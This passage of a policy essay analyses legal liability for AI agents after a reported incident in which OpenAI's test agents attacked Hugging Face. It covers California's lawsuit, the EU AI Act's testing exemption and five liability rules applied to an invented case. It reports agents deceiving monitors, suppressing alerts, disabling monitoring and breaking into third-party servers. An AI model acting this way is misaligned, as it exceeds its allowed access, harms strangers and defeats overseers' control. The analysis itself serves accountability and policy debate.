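OpenAI's wording changed between its two main accounts. In July, OpenAI (2026) called its own systems "models" and used "agent" for the intruder only when recounting what Hugging Face had detected. In August it wrote about agents throughout, and said that they can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". That wording seems convenient for a developer that wants to avoid blame, but OpenAI also admits in that document that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it had left some of its usual safeguards off. Neither company used agent language to deny responsibility, perhaps because there was hardly anybody else to blame, except possibly Anthropic's testing partner.

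The missing safeguards are more revealing than the wording. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Customers' agents therefore had protection that OpenAI's own agents lacked. A company has to turn off refusals to measure a model's hacking ability, but it can monitor the model without lowering the result, and OpenAI now requires such monitoring.

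Under the earlier model, one possible explanation is that a failure in front of customers costs revenue, whereas an internal test seems to risk nothing until something escapes. OpenAI doesn't give this reason, and simpler ones could also explain it, such as the cost of the extra computing or a failure to imagine what the agents could do together.

### *California v. OpenAI*

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. Xinhua reports that the complaint accuses the company of unfair competition, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly.

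Bonta holds OpenAI responsible for the attack, rather than its models, because the company built and ran them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

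California's law bars defendants from blaming the machine but still lets them argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so this case may show how much of the autonomy defence survives there. OpenAI has already made that argument harder for itself. According to Forlini, it conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, which the state's lawyers will presumably quote, OpenAI wrote that they "should have".

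OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Google give that reply some support, but if every lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too. The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. In the parts of the reply that Boone quotes, OpenAI does not blame the agents.

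The money at stake is hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once for each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a deceptive statement reached, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The most important request is probably for a court order to change how OpenAI works, which could require monitoring or isolation directly instead of relying on the threat of damages to make them worthwhile.

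But monitoring alone may not be enough. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had found that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions that a legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The law generally applies to someone who *knowingly* accesses a computer without permission, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing until afterwards. The false tip raises the same problem, because laws against false police reports usually require that someone knew the report was false. Laws that require knowledge make it easier for a company to escape responsibility when its software acts without anyone at the company knowing.

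### Is a test that escapes still a test?

In Europe, calling work on AI "research" may relieve a developer of more legal obligations than calling the AI a "tool" or an "agent". The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. But it exempts "research, testing or development activity" on AI before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes this exemption in a memorandum on AI used inside companies.

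*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

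Barry Scannell, a lawyer whom Bot Mutiny quotes from a Euronews interview, says that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it would be a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that they become enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab.

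The two readings correspond to the two versions of the tool label in the earlier model. On Scannell's reading, a developer gets the exemption by calling the work a test, even if the agents aren't properly contained. On the official's, the exemption lasts only while the developer contains them, so the label restrains what the agents can do. The second reading is better for safety, but the text doesn't clearly support it. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but this phrase refers to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the lab.

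The Commission has other arguments. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply across a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part in the Hugging Face attack, with roughly 5% of the activity by METR and Redwood's estimate. If it was already on the market in early July, OpenAI can't easily claim that the exemption covers the model's part in the attack. The Act may apply more easily to the cases in Anthropic's October report, because they include internal use as well as evaluations, and an employee who uses Claude for work isn't testing it. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally.

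A fine wouldn't compensate Hugging Face or its customers, and European product liability may not help them much either. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar interviewed by Soares, points out that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want the incident to happen, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it.

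### One damaged server under five rules

Several proposals would make the choice between "tool" and "agent" matter less. They are easiest to compare using an invented case. A bakery owner tells an AI agent to move the shop's website to a new host and gives it access to the bakery's two accounts. When a file is missing, the agent finds a stranger's password exposed online, logs in to the stranger's server to look for a copy, and deletes data that costs $100,000 to restore.

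| Rule | Who pays the stranger | Autonomy level it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Liability follows control of the step that failed | The developer, if only it could enforce the agent's limits | High, but inside limits that the software enforces |
| Employer-style liability | The bakery or the developer, depending on which counts as the employer | The middle level in the earlier example, if the developer pays |
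| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | Those who designed, deployed or used the agent; the standard alone doesn't divide the bill | As much as the agent can handle with the care expected of a person |
| Accountability grows with the user's understanding | Mostly the developer, since a baker can't assess the risk | Low for the public, higher for expert customers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | Lower where strangers could be harmed, little change elsewhere |

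The developer would pay under all of these rules if it had been running the agent in its own test. The rules lead to different results only when a customer might share the cost.

An interaction-based framework proposed in 2026 would assign liability according to who controlled the relevant step. In the bakery case, the owner chose the task and the two accounts, while the developer decided whether the software would stop the agent from logging in anywhere else. The developer's step failed, so the developer would be liable. If the owner had pasted in a list of other people's passwords and told the agent to use whatever worked, the owner would be liable.

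This rule focuses on the safeguard that would have prevented the damage. It also doesn't penalise a developer for letting the agent work all night, as long as the agent can't leave the accounts it was given. Its weakness is that a developer can formally hand over control without doing so in practice. The developer could add a settings page for choosing which systems the agent may use, with "all" already ticked, and then argue that the bakery controlled the step. A court would have to ask who could realistically have prevented the login. It would also need a reliable record of thousands of steps, and the developer usually keeps that record.

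**Employment.** An employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If the same rule applied to AI, the stranger wouldn't have to prove that a particular safeguard was missing. But it's hard to decide who the employer is. The bakery gave the order and benefits from the work, but it didn't train the agent and can't see how it makes decisions. A bank that builds and tests its own agent on a developer's model looks more like an employer. For a consumer product, the developer fits that role better.

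Suppose a bakery's AI agent breaks into another company's servers, though nobody at the bakery told it to. If the bakery has to pay for the damage, the developer has little reason to be careful, because a baker who doesn't expect an agent to break into servers won't ask for a discount to cover that risk.

Employers also aren't usually liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing their own purposes. A developer might claim that its agent was doing that. One of the agents at OpenAI wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", which a lawyer could stretch to mean that it had left work. Logging in to a server to finish the bakery's task looks more like doing the job badly, which employers are liable for. Lawmakers who adopt this rule should probably exclude the defence altogether for software, or developers will use agent framing again to argue about the scope of employment.

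In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address laws that depend on what someone knew or intended. AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a company could escape such laws by using software instead of a person. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the conduct by objective standards. A court could ask whether the act met the standard of reasonable care, or presume that the actor intended the foreseeable consequences. The people and companies behind the software would then be responsible.

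A human technician who used a stranger's password to get into a server and delete data would clearly fall short of that standard, and so does the agent, whether its maker calls it a tool or an agent. The standard would help most with claims like the one under California's computer crime law. Ayres and Balkin use the word "agent" without granting software any rights or duties, which shows that calling software an agent need not shield anyone from liability. A court could use their standard to decide whether a wrong occurred, but it would still need another rule, such as one of the first two, to divide the $100,000 between the bakery and the developer.

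A proposal published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, would hold users more accountable the better they can understand the risk. The baker would owe little, while a hosting company whose engineers had chosen the same unattended mode would owe much more. This would give developers a reason to sell cautious agents to the public and more autonomous ones to experts, and to explain the risks clearly.

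This rule could also encourage developers to give customers excessive documentation and then claim that they understood the risk. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code were professionals who could understand the risk, yet most of them missed it. A court applying this rule would have to consider what users could understand when they approved an action, as well as their qualifications. The stranger who was harmed may also be unable to collect compensation if most of the liability falls on an expert user who has no money.

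The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described the draft in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

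The stranger would have the simplest claim under this rule, and the developer would gain nothing by calling the agent a tool. But the draft is aimed at harm to third parties, so the developer could still use its terms of service to make users pay for their own losses, and could leave a shopping agent no safer than before. The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. If a user tells an agent to get the file "whatever it takes", the developer may say that the user intended the result.

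Under any of these rules, an indemnity in the developer's terms could pass the $100,000 back to the bakery. A rule meant to change the developer's design therefore has to limit such indemnities, at least for customers who couldn't have prevented the damage.

### Slower releases and larger firms

The usual objection is that heavier liability would delay useful products, and there is a sound economic argument for it. Under full liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes but doesn't receive all the benefit, because customers often gain more than they pay. Suppose that in the earlier example, the system that never asks gives its users an extra 6 in benefits that the developer can't charge for, while the other two give nothing extra. That system is then worth 10 after harm, and the middle one is worth 9. But the developer still nets only 4 from it and 9 from the middle one, so it chooses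 the middle one and the better product stays off the market.

How much this matters depends on whether those unpaid benefits are larger than the harm that escapes liability, and nobody has measured either for AI agents. The summer's events show that weak precautions can also cause delays. OpenAI paused training, held back its largest planned run and moved staff to security and safety work, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", before any court had ordered it to. Soares reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a pause so that safety research can catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea. They have an obvious reason to prefer slowing down together, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. Liability that applies to all developers would at least spread the burden.

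A narrower objection is that developers might test less. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were, and a company that feared lawsuits over testing accidents could decide not to run such tests. This is a good reason to attach liability to the escape rather than the test, as the Commission official's reading does. A developer could then run any tests it liked, as long as it contained them. Fear of lawsuits might still make companies report fewer incidents, and California's allegation about the 80 incidents suggests that voluntary disclosure is already unreliable.

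Heavier liability could also favour large firms. Suppose that adequate monitoring and insurance cost $2 million a year. A developer with 10 million customers could cover that by charging each customer 20 cents, while one with 20,000 customers would have to charge each $100. The largest developers can also survive a long lawsuit.

For very large accidents, small developers have the advantage. A start-up with $1 million in assets that causes $50 million of damage can pay only 2% of it, so it stands to lose less than OpenAI would. Compulsory insurance would make the start-up bear more of the risk, but it would also raise its costs, and Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. Governments could help small developers by reducing their fixed costs, for instance by paying for shared testing facilities that keep agents off the internet.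 Exempting these developers from liability would be the wrong remedy, because the stranger's server costs the same to restore whoever built the agent.
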